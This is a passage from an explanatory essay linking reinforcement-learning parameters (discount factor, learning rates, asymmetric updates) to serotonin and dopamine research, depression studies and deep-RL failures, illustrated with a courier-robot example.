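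In offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without trying actions itself, a lower γ can nevertheless act as a form of pessimism. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that lowering γ yields the same policy as assuming a small chance, ε, of landing in the worst possible state at every step. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 corresponds to an ε of about 4%.

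They tested that change on a simulated walking robot, scored roughly from 0 to 100. It raised one algorithm's score from 2.1 to 46.6 when the dataset contained 50 competent runs and 100 fragments of random behaviour, but lowered it from 62.0 to 52.2 when the dataset contained only the competent runs. Hu and colleagues call the mechanism coarse because a single parameter affects every state and action.

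An agent does not have to use the same γ in every state. According to *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024), it is easy to construct an environment where only a handful of states require a very high γ. *AdaGamma* (2026) therefore lets γ vary from state to state, but notes that most deep reinforcement learning still uses one fixed value throughout.

The result from Hu and colleagues also makes it hard to estimate γ in an animal, because an agent that cares little about the future can make exactly the same choices as one that expects disaster.

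### Serotonin and waiting

If serotonin sets γ, as Doya proposed, more serotonin should make an animal more patient. Much of the evidence concerns the dorsal raphe nucleus, one of the brainstem clusters that release serotonin. According to OIST's *Systems Neurobiology Group*, Doya's colleagues found in 2011 that serotonin neurons there became more active while rats waited for delayed rewards. The next year they suppressed these neurons with a drug, and the rats became worse at waiting.

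Schweighofer, Tanaka and their colleagues found similar results in people when they lowered volunteers' serotonin by restricting dietary tryptophan, which the body uses to make it. According to Taira (2022), in *The Role of Serotonin Neurons in Mouse Reward-based Behaviors*, the volunteers looked less far ahead when predicting rewards and preferred small immediate rewards to large later ones, as they would with a lower γ. However, Lan and Browning (2022) warn in *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* that parameters fitted to behaviour in one task often fail to carry over to others, so a lower γ in choices between rewards may not extend to everything a person does.

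Optogenetics allows a more precise test, because researchers can make chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switch them on or off through an optical fibre. Miyazaki and colleagues trained mice to keep their noses in a hole until food arrived. On some trials no food came, and the mice waited longer before giving up when the researchers switched on their serotonin neurons.

Perhaps the mice simply enjoyed the stimulation. But it did not prolong the nose-pokes that they made spontaneously, as it should have if it were rewarding. Fonseca and colleagues also found longer waiting, in a task where mice waited for a tone associated with reward, and saw no preference for places where the mice had received stimulation. (Some other laboratories did find a rewarding effect, which they traced to neurons that release a second transmitter, glutamate.)

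The most direct evidence for a change in γ comes from choices between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Doya and colleagues report that silencing serotonin neurons at the moment of decision made mice choose more impulsively, and activating them had the opposite effect.

### Patience, confidence or stillness?

Serotonin might also make an animal wait longer without raising γ, by making the wait less unpleasant, making the animal more confident that the reward will come, or suppressing movement. Three further experiments help to separate these explanations.

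Miyazaki and colleagues varied how likely the food was and how predictable its timing was. Stimulation had the greatest effect when food was likely but its timing was uncertain.

Taira made mice press a lever for a delayed reward instead of keeping still. Switching on the serotonin neurons made mice wait longer when they had to stay motionless, but it did not make them keep pressing the lever for longer, and it slowed their presses. Switching the neurons off shortened motionless waiting and again did not change how long mice persisted at the lever.

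Lottem and colleagues gave mice two feeding sites on opposite walls. Each nose poke might bring water, but the chance fell with every poke, so the mouse had to decide when to switch sites. Stimulated mice made more pokes and stayed longer.

| Effect of activating serotonin neurons | Higher γ | Waiting still costs less | More confidence in reward | Less movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More choices of the larger, later reward | Fits | Fits | Fits, if delay raises doubt | Possibly |
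| Greatest effect on waiting when food is likely but its timing uncertain | Does not fit | Fits only in part | Fits | Does not fit |
| No change in persistence at a lever | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit | Fits only in part |
| Longer, active stays at a feeding site | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |

Confidence fits the second result because of how a mouse should update its beliefs as it waits. If food comes on 75% of trials and the mouse has already waited longer than 90% of the usual delays, the chance that food is still coming is 0.75 × 0.1/(0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25), or about 23%. A mouse that began 95% confident would put that chance at 66%, so it has much more reason to stay. If food comes on only 25% of trials, raising the mouse's initial confidence by the same 20 points raises its estimate after the same wait from 3% to only 8%. If food always comes after exactly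 three seconds, a mouse still waiting at four seconds should know that none is coming, however confident it was at the start.

Doya and his colleagues found that simple discounting could not easily explain why stimulating serotonin neurons made mice wait longer for likely food but not for unlikely food. They reproduced the results with a model in which stimulation makes the mouse overestimate the prior probability of reward. The idea that stimulation makes waiting easier explains the results less well, because mice should then wait longer for unlikely food too.

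The feeding-site result is the reverse of what a higher γ should produce. Leaving delays the next reward but leads to better ones, so a more far-sighted mouse should leave sooner. For example, suppose the current site yields 40% as much as a fresh one three steps away, and the mouse must settle for one of them. Leaving is better when γ³ > 0.4, which means γ above about 0.74.

None of the four explanations fits every row of the table. The location of the stimulation also matters. Stimulating serotonin fibres in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, prolonged waiting almost as much as stimulating the dorsal raphe. Stimulation in the medial prefrontal cortex prolonged waiting only when the timing of the reward was uncertain. Stimulation in the nucleus accumbens, a deeper region, did not affect waiting, though in another laboratory's task it led mice to choose the larger, later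 reward more often. If serotonin set one γ for the whole brain, stimulation that made mice choose the later reward more often should also have made them wait longer.

### Time and resources

These results led Doya towards his 2021 conjecture that serotonin signals how much time and how many resources are available. Its expected effects, listed separately, include increases in γ and in confidence in reward as serotonin rises. The argument is partly evolutionary. The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, which absorbs light, and serotonin levels are higher by day than at night and in summer than in winter. Light means plentiful resources for many organisms, so Doya and colleagues suggest that serotonin began as a signal of good conditions, which different parts of the nervous system later used in different ways.

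The conjecture explains some things that a change in γ cannot. For example, it would fit the slower lever-pressing of Taira's mice, because an animal with plenty of time has no need to hurry. But its many expected effects also make it harder to refute, and it does not by itself explain why stimulation did not make those mice persist longer at the lever.

On this theory, low serotonin doesn't lead directly to depression either. According to Doya and his colleagues, an animal that is short of time should act quickly and take risks, so low serotonin should make it risk-seeking. It would become inactive only where every worthwhile reward comes after an initial loss, as at the robot's dock.

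Doya and his colleagues suggest testing the idea on simulated or physical robots with limited resources. A courier robot built this way might lower its γ as its battery ran down, since it would have less time left to collect any reward. If driving to a charging station brought an immediate reward of −1 and a reward of 10 after 20 steps, the robot would stop going to the charger once a low battery had pushed γ below 0.89. Its battery would then stay low, and so would γ. They do not describe such a trap, but it is mathematically possible.

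## The learning rate: rigid agents, unstable agents and the serotonin theory of flexibility

An agent with a well-chosen discount factor can still act on outdated value estimates. The learning rate, α, determines how long the estimates stay outdated and how far a run of good or bad luck can move them.

### How long a memory lasts

Suppose the courier robot keeps a single estimate, V, of what one errand pays, and each attempt ends with a reward r. The usual update then becomes:

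V ← V + α(r − V) = (1 − α)V + αr

Every new outcome shrinks the influence of all earlier ones by the factor 1 − α. If r₁ is the latest reward, r₂ the one before it, and so on, a long-running estimate is:

V = αr₁ + α(1 − α)r₂ + α(1 − α)²r₃ + …

The weights decay exponentially with age and add up to 1. The average age of an outcome in this sum, counting the latest as 1, is 1/α, which is why the memory covers about ten outcomes at α = 0.1. At that rate, the last ten outcomes carry 65% of the weight and older ones carry the rest, so there is no sharp cut-off.

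A short memory makes for a noisy estimate. If the rewards are independent and have variance σ², the variance of the estimate is σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

σ²[α² + α²(1 − α)² + α²(1 − α)⁴ + …] = ασ²/(2 − α)

More experience makes an ordinary average steadier, but it does not reduce this noise, because an agent with a constant α discards old evidence as fast as it gathers new evidence. At α = 0.1 its estimate is always about as noisy as an average of 19 outcomes, and at α = 0.5 about as noisy as an average of three.

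### Too slow or too jumpy

Suppose the robot can take each parcel to the office, for a reward of 10 if the door is open and 0 if it is locked, or leave it in the mailroom for a guaranteed reward of 5. During a renovation the office is open 20% of the time, so the average reward there is 2. After the renovation it is open 80% of the time, and the average rises to 8. The robot goes to the place with the higher estimated reward, except on one trip in ten, when it tries the other.

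| α | Memory (outcomes) | Typical error in the office estimate once it has settled near 8 | Office visits needed to notice that the renovation is over | Locked doors in a row that make the robot give up on an office worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.3 | 69 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

(The fourth column follows the average path of the estimate, which starts at 2 and has to pass 5. Luck will make individual robots faster or slower.)

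With α = 0.01, the robot needs 69 visits to the office to learn that it is now the better choice. It goes there on only one trip in ten, so this takes about 690 trips. On about 620 of these it goes to the mailroom instead and gives up an average reward of 3 per trip. Throughout this time it is pessimistic, in that its estimate is below the reward it could get.

With α = 0.5, the robot notices the improvement almost at once, but a single locked door cuts its estimate for the office from 8 to 4. It then goes back to the mailroom until an occasional visit to the office succeeds. Since the door is locked on one visit in five, the robot keeps abandoning the better option. With α = 0.1, it would return to the mailroom only after five locked doors in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 on any given five visits.

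### Why neither robot is a pessimist by nature

If the office had got worse instead of better, the robot with α = 0.01 would have taken the same 69 visits to respond to the change. At each visit, its estimate would have been too high by as much as it was too low when the office improved. After n visits, the average error is (1 − α)ⁿ times the initial error and has the same sign. A high α also favors neither overestimates nor underestimates, because lucky runs push the estimate too high as often as unlucky runs push it too low, and the estimate is right on average.

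A learning rate that is the same for good and bad outcomes can therefore make an agent slow or unstable, but it does not by itself bias the agent towards pessimism. That bias has to come from something else, such as different learning rates for good and bad outcomes.

An agent's own choices can also make one error last longer than another. A robot that overestimates the office goes there on nine trips in ten, so the 69 visits it needs to correct its estimate take about 77 trips. A robot that underestimates the office goes there on only one trip in ten, so it needs about 690. Both robots have the same learning rate, and the second error lasts nine times as long only because the robot rarely visits the office.

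At α = 0, experience doesn't change the agent's estimates, so a low estimate stays low. Some neural networks end up close to this setting, though nobody would choose it for an agent that is supposed to keep learning.

### Failures in deep networks

When a table stores each estimate separately, as in Jueng's grid, a wide range of learning rates works. The range is narrower for a neural network, because each of its weights affects many estimates. In the simplest version, the estimate is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the situation. One update then changes the estimate by α times δ times the sum of the squared features.

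If there are 50 features and each equals 1, α = 0.1 moves the estimate by five times the error. An error of 1 becomes −4, then 16, then −64, and the estimates diverge. Any α above 0.04 causes this divergence, whereas α = 0.01 halves the error with each update. This limit depends on the network's features, and a deep network changes its features as it learns, so a step size that was safe at the start may not stay safe.

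An agent can also train well for a long time and then suddenly get much worse. Dohare, Lan and Mahmood (2023) studied such cases in *Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and traced much of the trouble to Adam, a widely used optimiser (the part of the program that turns errors into changes in the weights). Adam divides a running average of recent gradients (the directions in which the weights should move) by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, the first average has a memory of about ten updates and the second has a memory of about a thousand.

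If the gradients have been tiny for a while and then jump to a larger, steady size, Adam's average of the gradients catches up long before its average of their squares, which is in the denominator. Ten updates after the jump, Adam changes the weights by about 6.5 times as much as it will once both averages have settled. Giving both averages the same memory prevents the ratio from exceeding 1, and Dohare, Lan and Mahmood found that this small change prevented much of the collapse. A lower α would make these large weight changes smaller, but the optimiser would still produce them.

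Other networks fail gradually. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of picture apart. It learned the early tasks well, but by the 2,000th it had lost much of its ability to learn, at every step size they tried, and in some cases it did worse than a linear model. A simulated ant that had to keep walking as the ground's friction changed also lost its ability to adapt.

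This is loss of plasticity, and changing α does not fix it. Many units in such networks may have stopped responding to any input. A unit whose output is always zero passes no gradient back to its own weights, so raising α still leaves them unchanged. Continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values did work.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described a related problem in *Normalization and Effective Learning Rates in Reinforcement Learning*. Many networks rescale their internal signals, so doubling all the weights in a layer leaves its output unchanged. But the larger the weights, the less difference an update of a given size makes. Weights tend to grow during training, so the network learns more and more slowly even though the program's α stays the same. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning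 by Reducing Churn*, linked loss of plasticity to updates that also change the network's output for situations outside the current batch of data. Limiting these side effects helped the agents keep learning.

A network that has lost its plasticity behaves like an agent with α near zero. Its value estimates stay where they were when it stopped learning, so they will be too low if conditions then improve and too high if conditions worsen. This failure also has no built-in bias toward low or high estimates.

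### Noise and change call for opposite adjustments

No constant α suits every environment. Scholl and Klein-Flügge (2018), in *Understanding psychiatric disorder by capturing ecologically relevant features of learning and decision-making*, give the example of predicting a friend's mood. Last week is a good guide if her moods are stable, but if she is under stress and they change quickly, one needs to know how she felt an hour ago.

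Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, distinguish volatility, which is real change in the world, from stochasticity, which is noise in the outcomes. In a standard textbook model, a hidden quantity drifts by a random amount with variance v at each step, and the agent observes it with noise of variance s. The best constant α is then the solution of:

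α²/(1 − α) = v/s

If the ratio of drift variance to noise variance, v/s, is 0.01, the best α is about 0.10. Quadrupling the drift variance raises it to 0.18, while quadrupling the noise variance lowers it to 0.05. Both changes make outcomes more surprising, so an agent that responds only to surprise can't tell whether to learn faster or slower.

Mainen's theory of serotonin is about this kind of flexibility. If serotonin helps break down outdated beliefs, then activating serotonin neurons should speed up learning, and silencing them should interfere with it.

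### Learning that showed only after a pause

In the experiments by Fonseca and colleagues, mice showed no preference for places where researchers stimulated their serotonin neurons. *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards* (Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues, 2018) reanalyzed data from one of these experiments, in which four mice with light-sensitive serotonin neurons and four ordinary littermates chose repeatedly between two ports. On each trial, new water became available with 40% probability at one port and 10% at the other, and stayed there until the mouse collected it. The better port could change without warning every 50 to 150 trials. In each block of trials, the researchers delivered one second of light whenever the mouse chose one particular port.

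The mice started each trial when they liked. If they paused for less than about seven seconds first, they mostly repeated a choice that had just paid off and switched after one that hadn't. After longer pauses, their choices reflected dozens of earlier outcomes, like those of a reinforcement learner with a low α. Stimulation raised the learning rate behind these slower choices and had no visible effect on the quick ones. It affected learning on every stimulated trial, but the effect appeared only in later choices made after a long pause.

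A model in which stimulation changed the learning rate, α, explained the choices better than models in which stimulation acted as a reward or made the water more valuable. The effect disappeared when Iigaya and colleagues randomly shuffled which trials were labeled as stimulated.

However, on trials without stimulation, the mice with light-sensitive neurons learned more slowly than their ordinary littermates, and stimulation only brought them up to about the normal rate. Iigaya and colleagues suggest that the genetic modification or the long-term effects of repeated stimulation may have slowed their learning. The experiment had only four stimulated mice, and it is evidence that serotonin can affect α, but not that it can raise α above normal.

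### Neurons that track uncertainty

Grossman, Bari and Cohen recorded serotonin neurons in thirsty mice that licked one of two spouts for water (*Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty*, 2022; preprint 2020). Each spout's probability of giving water changed every 20 to 35 trials, and occasionally both changed at nearly the same time. Mice switched quickly when their favourite spout dropped from 90% to 10% while the other rose to 90%, but took longer when their favourite dropped from only 50% to 10%. A model with constant learning rates could not reproduce this difference.

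Grossman and colleagues' own model keeps a running average of the size of recent prediction errors, whatever their sign, which they call expected uncertainty. A mouse that has learned to expect water 90% of the time makes an error of 0.1 on nine trials in ten and 0.9 on the tenth, so its average error is 0.18. A dry trial produces an error of 0.9, far above that average. At a 50% spout, every outcome produces an error of 0.5, so the error on a dry trial equals the average. The model raises the learning rate when errors are larger than expected, and learns more slowly when expected uncertainty is high. To match the mice, Grossman and colleagues needed to vary only the learning rate for outcomes worse than expected.

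Between trials, the firing of 35 of the 66 serotonin neurons tracked expected uncertainty. As uncertainty rose, some of these neurons fired faster and others more slowly. In a simpler task, where the mice had no choices to make, 28 of 41 neurons also tracked expected uncertainty, although the animals' behaviour gave no clear sign that their learning rate varied. The brain may therefore keep track of uncertainty even when it isn't using that information to adjust learning.

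Grossman and colleagues then used a drug to inhibit the serotonin neurons of three mice. The difference between quick and slow switches shrank, much as it did in the model when they removed both kinds of uncertainty. The drug had no such effect on four control mice. Removing uncertainty from the model fixes the learning rate for bad outcomes at its usual middle value, so the model mainly loses the ability to adjust α rather than having a lower α.

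These findings do not support a simple rule that more serotonin means a higher learning rate. Activating serotonin neurons sped up learning in Iigaya's mice, but in Grossman's model a rise in expected uncertainty slows learning, and the activity of some neurons rose with that uncertainty while that of others fell. Serotonin may also have another role. *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value* measured serotonin release in the striatum, a region important for learning about rewards, and its results mostly favour the idea that serotonin rises when an animal expects something good and helps the animal persist.

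Grossman and colleagues offer a different explanation for the experiments on patience. A mouse waiting for food is learning, moment by moment, that no food has come. If stimulation increased expected uncertainty, the mouse would learn this more slowly and wait longer. That would explain why Lottem's mice stayed longer at a feeding site, which a higher γ could not explain. But slower learning should also have made Taira's mice press the lever for longer, which it did not.

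The direction of the effect is also awkward for a theory of depression. Matias and colleagues trained mice to associate some cues with reward, then reversed what the cues meant. Mice whose serotonin neurons were inhibited were slow to adjust when a cue stopped predicting reward, but adjusted normally when a cue began to predict it. These mice kept expecting reward after it had stopped. That fits Mainen's example of someone who can't adjust to life after an injury, but not someone who still expects the worst after life has improved.

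### Do depressed people learn at a different rate?

Scholl and Klein-Flügge describe a depressed patient who thoroughly enjoys an evening out with friends but declines the next invitation. She may have barely revised her belief about how pleasant such evenings are. If depression generally worked like this, patients should have low learning rates, which was the field's original hypothesis.

The laboratory evidence for a changed learning rate in depression is weak. Scholl and Klein-Flügge cite a meta-analysis that found no such change, and an online study of 1,400 people that found no link between simple reward learning and depressive symptoms. Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, reviewed experiments on depression and concluded that the pattern was too complicated for a simple change in learning rates to explain.

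*Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) covers 27 studies with 3,085 participants, 1,242 of them patients. Nine studies estimated a single learning rate for each person. On average, this rate was 0.2 standard deviations higher in patients, but the uncertainty interval included zero.

Because the studies had used different tasks and models, Pike and Robinson also used each participant's fitted parameters to simulate how that person would have behaved on five standard tasks, then fitted one common set of models to the results. The difference in the single learning rate fell to 0.04 standard deviations. The clearest difference, about 0.11, was faster learning from punishment. The error margins are extremely narrow, but they reflect millions of simulated observations, not additional patients, and the simulations carry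 over any mistakes in the original estimates.

Newer studies of people with milder symptoms also found little link between symptoms and learning. *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice dynamics to age* reports no strong association between adolescents' learning parameters and their anxiety or depression scores, though the evidence for the absence of one was only weak to moderate. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* reports that basic reinforcement learning appeared intact in people with a reduced capacity for interest or pleasure.

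### Failing to adjust to a changing world

A person could have a normal learning rate on average and still fail to raise it when the world becomes more volatile. Browning and colleagues reported this in 2015 for people prone to anxiety, in a task with electric shocks. In *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology*, Gagne, Zika and colleagues (2020) then asked whether the problem was associated with anxiety, depression, or both.

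In one study, 86 people, including 20 whose main diagnosis was major depression and 12 whose main diagnosis was generalised anxiety, chose between two shapes to win money or avoid shocks. In the stable half of the task, one shape produced the outcome 75% of the time. In the volatile half, one shape produced it 80% of the time, and the shapes switched roles every 20 trials. Most participants learned faster in the volatile half. Those with more of the symptoms that anxiety and depression share adjusted their learning rate less, mainly because they did not learn faster after outcomes that were better than expected. Symptoms specific to anxiety or to depression made no clear difference.

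An online experiment with 147 people, who won or lost points instead of receiving shocks, showed the same association. However, these participants as a group did not learn detectably faster in the volatile half, so it is less clear what normal adjustment would have been.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies*, reanalysed Gagne's first experiment and explained its results without any difference in learning rates. Each shape displayed the size of its possible outcome, and participants had to combine this with the probability they had learned. Patients gave about 36% weight to a shortcut that considers only the size, compared with 14% for everyone else. Someone who often ignores probabilities will seem slow to learn them. Their model fitted the choices better than the one with flexible learning rates, and its estimated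 learning rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Gagne's task also varied only volatility, so it could not show how people responded to noise. McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, varied both. Among their first 80 participants, the more anxious ones switched more readily after a loss when outcomes were noisier. This pattern did not reappear when they analysed 152 people in a pre-registered repeat, where anxiety was associated with a different pattern.

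People don't always raise their learning rate when the environment is volatile. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, both adolescents and adults had a lower estimated learning rate in the volatile environment than in the stable one, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. A failure to raise α is hard to interpret as a symptom in a task where people in general don't raise it.

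The largest test came from Fang and Piray (a different Fang), who had 2,532 people catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The volatility of the bird's movements and the strength of the wind varied independently. Participants moved a bucket after every drop, so the researchers could measure α almost directly by dividing how far someone moved the bucket by how far it had missed the last bag. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression had a higher learning rate overall, but they adjusted it to volatility as much as anyone else.

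Fang and Piray suggest that this could explain some of the earlier results. Someone whose learning rate is already high has little room to raise it further, so they may seem to adjust less. Fang and Piray also identified 349 people who responded to noise as if it were change, learning faster when they should have slowed down. This group had more symptoms of anxiety and depression than people with the opposite problem, although the overall difference among the three groups compared was not statistically significant.

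The link with the overall learning rate is statistically reliable but very small. The published test statistic corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, so the learning rate accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in symptoms. A higher learning rate also would not explain why someone's expectations stay low, since it would make expectations swing more in both directions. But when 723 of these people later played two matched games, one for gains and one to avoid losses, the association was stronger in the game with losses.

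## Unequal learning from good and bad outcomes, and how it produces pessimism

A single learning rate doesn't bias an agent's value estimates, because the agent learns equally fast from good and bad surprises. If it learns faster from bad surprises, its estimates settle below the true values, and further experience doesn't correct them.

### Where the estimate settles

Suppose the courier robot uses a learning rate α⁺ after a positive prediction error and α⁻ after a negative one. The office pays 1 if the door is open, which happens with probability p, and 0 if it is locked. The robot's estimate, V, lies between 0 and 1, so an open door always produces a positive error, 1 − V, and a locked door always produces a negative one, −V. On average, each visit changes V by:

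α⁺p(1 − V) − α⁻(1 − p)V

V stops drifting when the two terms cancel:

V = α⁺p / (α⁺p + α⁻(1 − p))

With equal rates, V = p, the true average. If α⁻ is four times α⁺ and the office is open 80% of the time, V = 0.8/(0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5. At that value, each locked door moves the estimate four times as far as an open one, which offsets open doors being four times as common.

| Chance that the office is open | Estimate if α⁻ = α⁺ | Estimate if α⁻ = 4α⁺ | Estimate if α⁺ = 4α⁻ |
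|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula doesn't contain the number of visits, so ten thousand visits leave the same bias as one thousand. Lowering both rates by the same factor makes V fluctuate less around 0.5, but it doesn't move V towards 0.8, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the rates. The bias disappears when the outcome is certain. If the door is always open, there are no negative errors, so α⁻ never applies and V climbs to 1, even if slowly.

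An agent like this therefore undervalues uncertain options but not certain ones. After the renovation, the office gave a reward of 10 on 80% of visits, and the mailroom always gave 5. With α⁻ at four times α⁺, the robot would value the office at 5 instead of 8, the same as the mailroom. At five times, it would value the office at about 4.4 and take most of its parcels to the mailroom, losing an average of 3 in reward on each of those trips. The slow learner with α = 0.01 corrected its mistake after about 690 trips. This robot never corrects its mistake, even though it still visits the office on one trip in ten, provided both learning rates are small enough that a lucky run rarely raises its estimate above 5.

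The bias also compounds along a route. If the robot must get through two such doors in a row to earn a reward of 1, the trip is worth 0.64 without discounting, but the robot values it at only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

### Do depressed people learn this way?

*Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) takes up an earlier suggestion by Daniel Bennett and Yael Niv that depression lowers α⁺ and either raises α⁻ or leaves it unchanged. This would explain why depressed people often avoid risks, and why they might expect little even if they enjoy rewards as much as anyone. Perhaps surprisingly, there is a lack of evidence that depression dulls the immediate pleasure of a reward.

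The evidence for the asymmetry is mixed. In Pike and Robinson's meta-analysis, patients learned faster from punishments and slightly more slowly from rewards, but this pattern appeared only in the simulations. When they pooled the published estimates in the conventional way, the only difference was a lower inverse temperature, β, in patients. Only 14 of the 27 studies had estimated separate learning rates for reward and punishment, so the conventional method had fewer estimates to pool.

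*Challenging the negative learning bias hypothesis of depression* cites several studies in which depressed patients made more variable choices but had normal learning rates for rewards and punishments. In *Depression is associated with reduced outcome sensitivity*, Pulcu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 people with current depression, 39 who had recovered and 40 healthy volunteers. They linked depression to a weaker response to outcomes. If the response were equally weaker for gains and losses, it would pull expectations towards zero rather than downwards.

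### Many estimates instead of one

Distributional reinforcement learning, a method from artificial intelligence, uses the asymmetry to learn the whole range of likely rewards, not just their average. The agent keeps many estimates of the same reward, each in a channel with its own α⁺ and α⁻. Channels with a higher α⁻ settle on low estimates, and channels with a higher α⁺ settle on high ones.

For the office that is open 80% of the time, three channels with α⁻ at four times, equal to, and a quarter of α⁺ settle at 0.50, 0.80 and 0.94, an average of about 0.75. Silencing the most optimistic channel lowers the average to 0.65, even though the other two work as before. If the office were always open, all three would settle at 1, and silencing one would not change the average.

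Dabney and colleagues reported in 2020 that dopamine neurons seem to work in a similar way. When rewards varied unpredictably, each neuron had a reward size that left its firing unchanged, which indicates the neuron's prediction. Some neurons responded more steeply to rewards above their prediction, others to rewards below it, and many fell in between. Neurons that responded more steeply to rewards above their prediction tended to have higher predictions, as the theory requires, and the researchers could reconstruct the actual distribution of rewards from the neurons' combined responses.

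### The theory of the missing optimists

Botvinick and colleagues propose that depression silences the optimistic dopamine neurons. They build on experiments by Anthony Grace's group on the ventral tegmental area, a dopamine centre in the midbrain where many dopamine neurons are silent even in healthy animals. After weeks of mild stress, a standard way to model depression in rodents, many more of these neurons were silent, while those still active fired much as before. In other experiments, silencing dopamine neurons in this area could produce depression-like behaviour, and stimulating the area could prevent it.

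The human evidence is less direct. About 35% of people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, also have depression. In a study of late-life depression, people with fewer dopamine neurons in this area had worse symptoms. But these neurons had died, whereas Grace's group thinks depression silences neurons reversibly.

If stress silenced dopamine neurons at random, their bursts after good surprises and their dips after bad ones would shrink, and patients should learn less from both. Yet many studies report that depressed people learn less from good outcomes but learn normally, or even more strongly, from bad ones. If the silenced neurons were mostly optimistic, those left would have a higher α⁻ than α⁺, which would produce Bennett and Niv's asymmetry.

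Botvinick and colleagues removed the optimistic channels from a simulated agent and compared it with an intact one. The altered agent put a lower value on a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing $1, and its total prediction error was smaller, especially after wins. It learned faster when one of two actions lost $1 than when one of them won $1. It also came to prefer a guaranteed 50 cents to an even chance of $1 or nothing. The mechanism can therefore produce the symptoms in a simulation, but these results don't show that it does so in patients.

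They call the selective loss of optimistic neurons the most speculative part of the theory. In its favour, recent work found that neurons in the striatum with D1 dopamine receptors represent the optimistic side of the range of rewards, and those with D2 receptors represent the pessimistic side. A disease could therefore affect one side more than the other. The same imbalance could arise without silencing any neurons, if individual neurons changed how strongly they responded to good and bad surprises.

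Researchers can test this theory in animals. If it is correct, recordings after weeks of mild stress should show unusually few optimistic dopamine neurons, and the silencing should be confined to circuits involving D1 receptors. Inhibiting D1 neurons in the striatum for a long time should produce depression-like symptoms, while inhibiting D2 neurons should not.

Some results are hard to reconcile with the theory unless different kinds of stress affect dopamine differently. *Behavioral Animal Models and Neural-Circuit Framework of Depressive Disorder* describes experiments on rodents under chronic social defeat, another standard model of depression. Activating their dopamine neurons made the depression-like behaviour worse, and inhibiting a group of them restored some interest in rewards. *Dynamic dopamine signaling, prediction error, and microcircuit mechanisms in stress-induced depression-like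 behaviors* treats the distributional account as promising, but calls for testing the same animals on several kinds of decision, before and after stress.

It is also hard to explain why low estimates would produce low mood. Botvinick and colleagues rely on studies in which people's momentary happiness rose with the value they expected. Eldar and colleagues instead propose that mood follows prediction errors, which are often positive for a pessimist. A robot that expects 0.5 from an office worth 0.8 has an average prediction error of +0.3, which should put it in a good mood. If its mood averaged the errors after weighting them by α⁺ and α⁻, the result would be zero, because V settles only when that weighted average is zero. Neither calculation gives a low mood, so the theory works only if mood depends on expectations themselves.

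### Dopamine, serotonin or both

Botvinick and colleagues attribute the fault to the dopamine system, which in Doya's scheme only carries the prediction error. If they are right, serotonin is not the only chemical that sets a mood-like parameter.

Serotonin could still affect the same asymmetry. *Serotonin modulates asymmetric learning from reward and punishment in healthy human volunteers* reports that a prolonged course of an SSRI changed the balance between learning from rewards and from punishments, without affecting the model's other parameters. A single dose had no significant effect, but the difference between the single dose and the longer course was not significant either. Grossman's results in mice also suggest that serotonin affects learning from bad outcomes in particular.

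Balasubramani, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2014), in *An extended reinforcement learning model of basal ganglia*, give serotonin a different job. In their model, dopamine carries the prediction error, while serotonin sets a weight, w, on risk. The agent learns each option's average reward, Q, and the variance of that reward, h. When Q is positive, it chooses by:

U = Q − wh

(When Q is negative, the sign before wh changes, so the agent seeks risk when it faces losses.) Real bees were offered blue flowers that always held one drop of nectar and yellow flowers, a third of which held three drops and the rest none. Both kinds averaged one drop, but the bees mostly chose blue. The simulated bee does too, because the nectar in yellow flowers has a variance of 2. It estimates both averages correctly, so it avoids risk without being pessimistic.

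An agent whose α⁻ is four times its α⁺ would also choose the blue flowers, but for a different reason, since it would value the yellow ones at only a third of a drop. An observer cannot tell from the preference alone which mechanism produced it.

The model also fits an experiment in which monkeys with reduced serotonin chose a risky amount of juice more often. To match their choices, Balasubramani and colleagues lowered w from 1.99 to 1.66. Unlike low serotonin in the monkeys, Botvinick's simulated depression made an agent less willing to gamble.

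### Why engineers make agents pessimistic

Artificial agents are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the agent's estimates of them have random errors of about 1, the highest estimate will be around 1.5 on average. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated, and temporal-difference learning then passes that error back to earlier states.

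A common remedy is to train two value networks and learn from the lower of their estimates. As *A Tutorial* (2025) gives it, the target for each update is:

r + γ × min(Q₁, Q₂)

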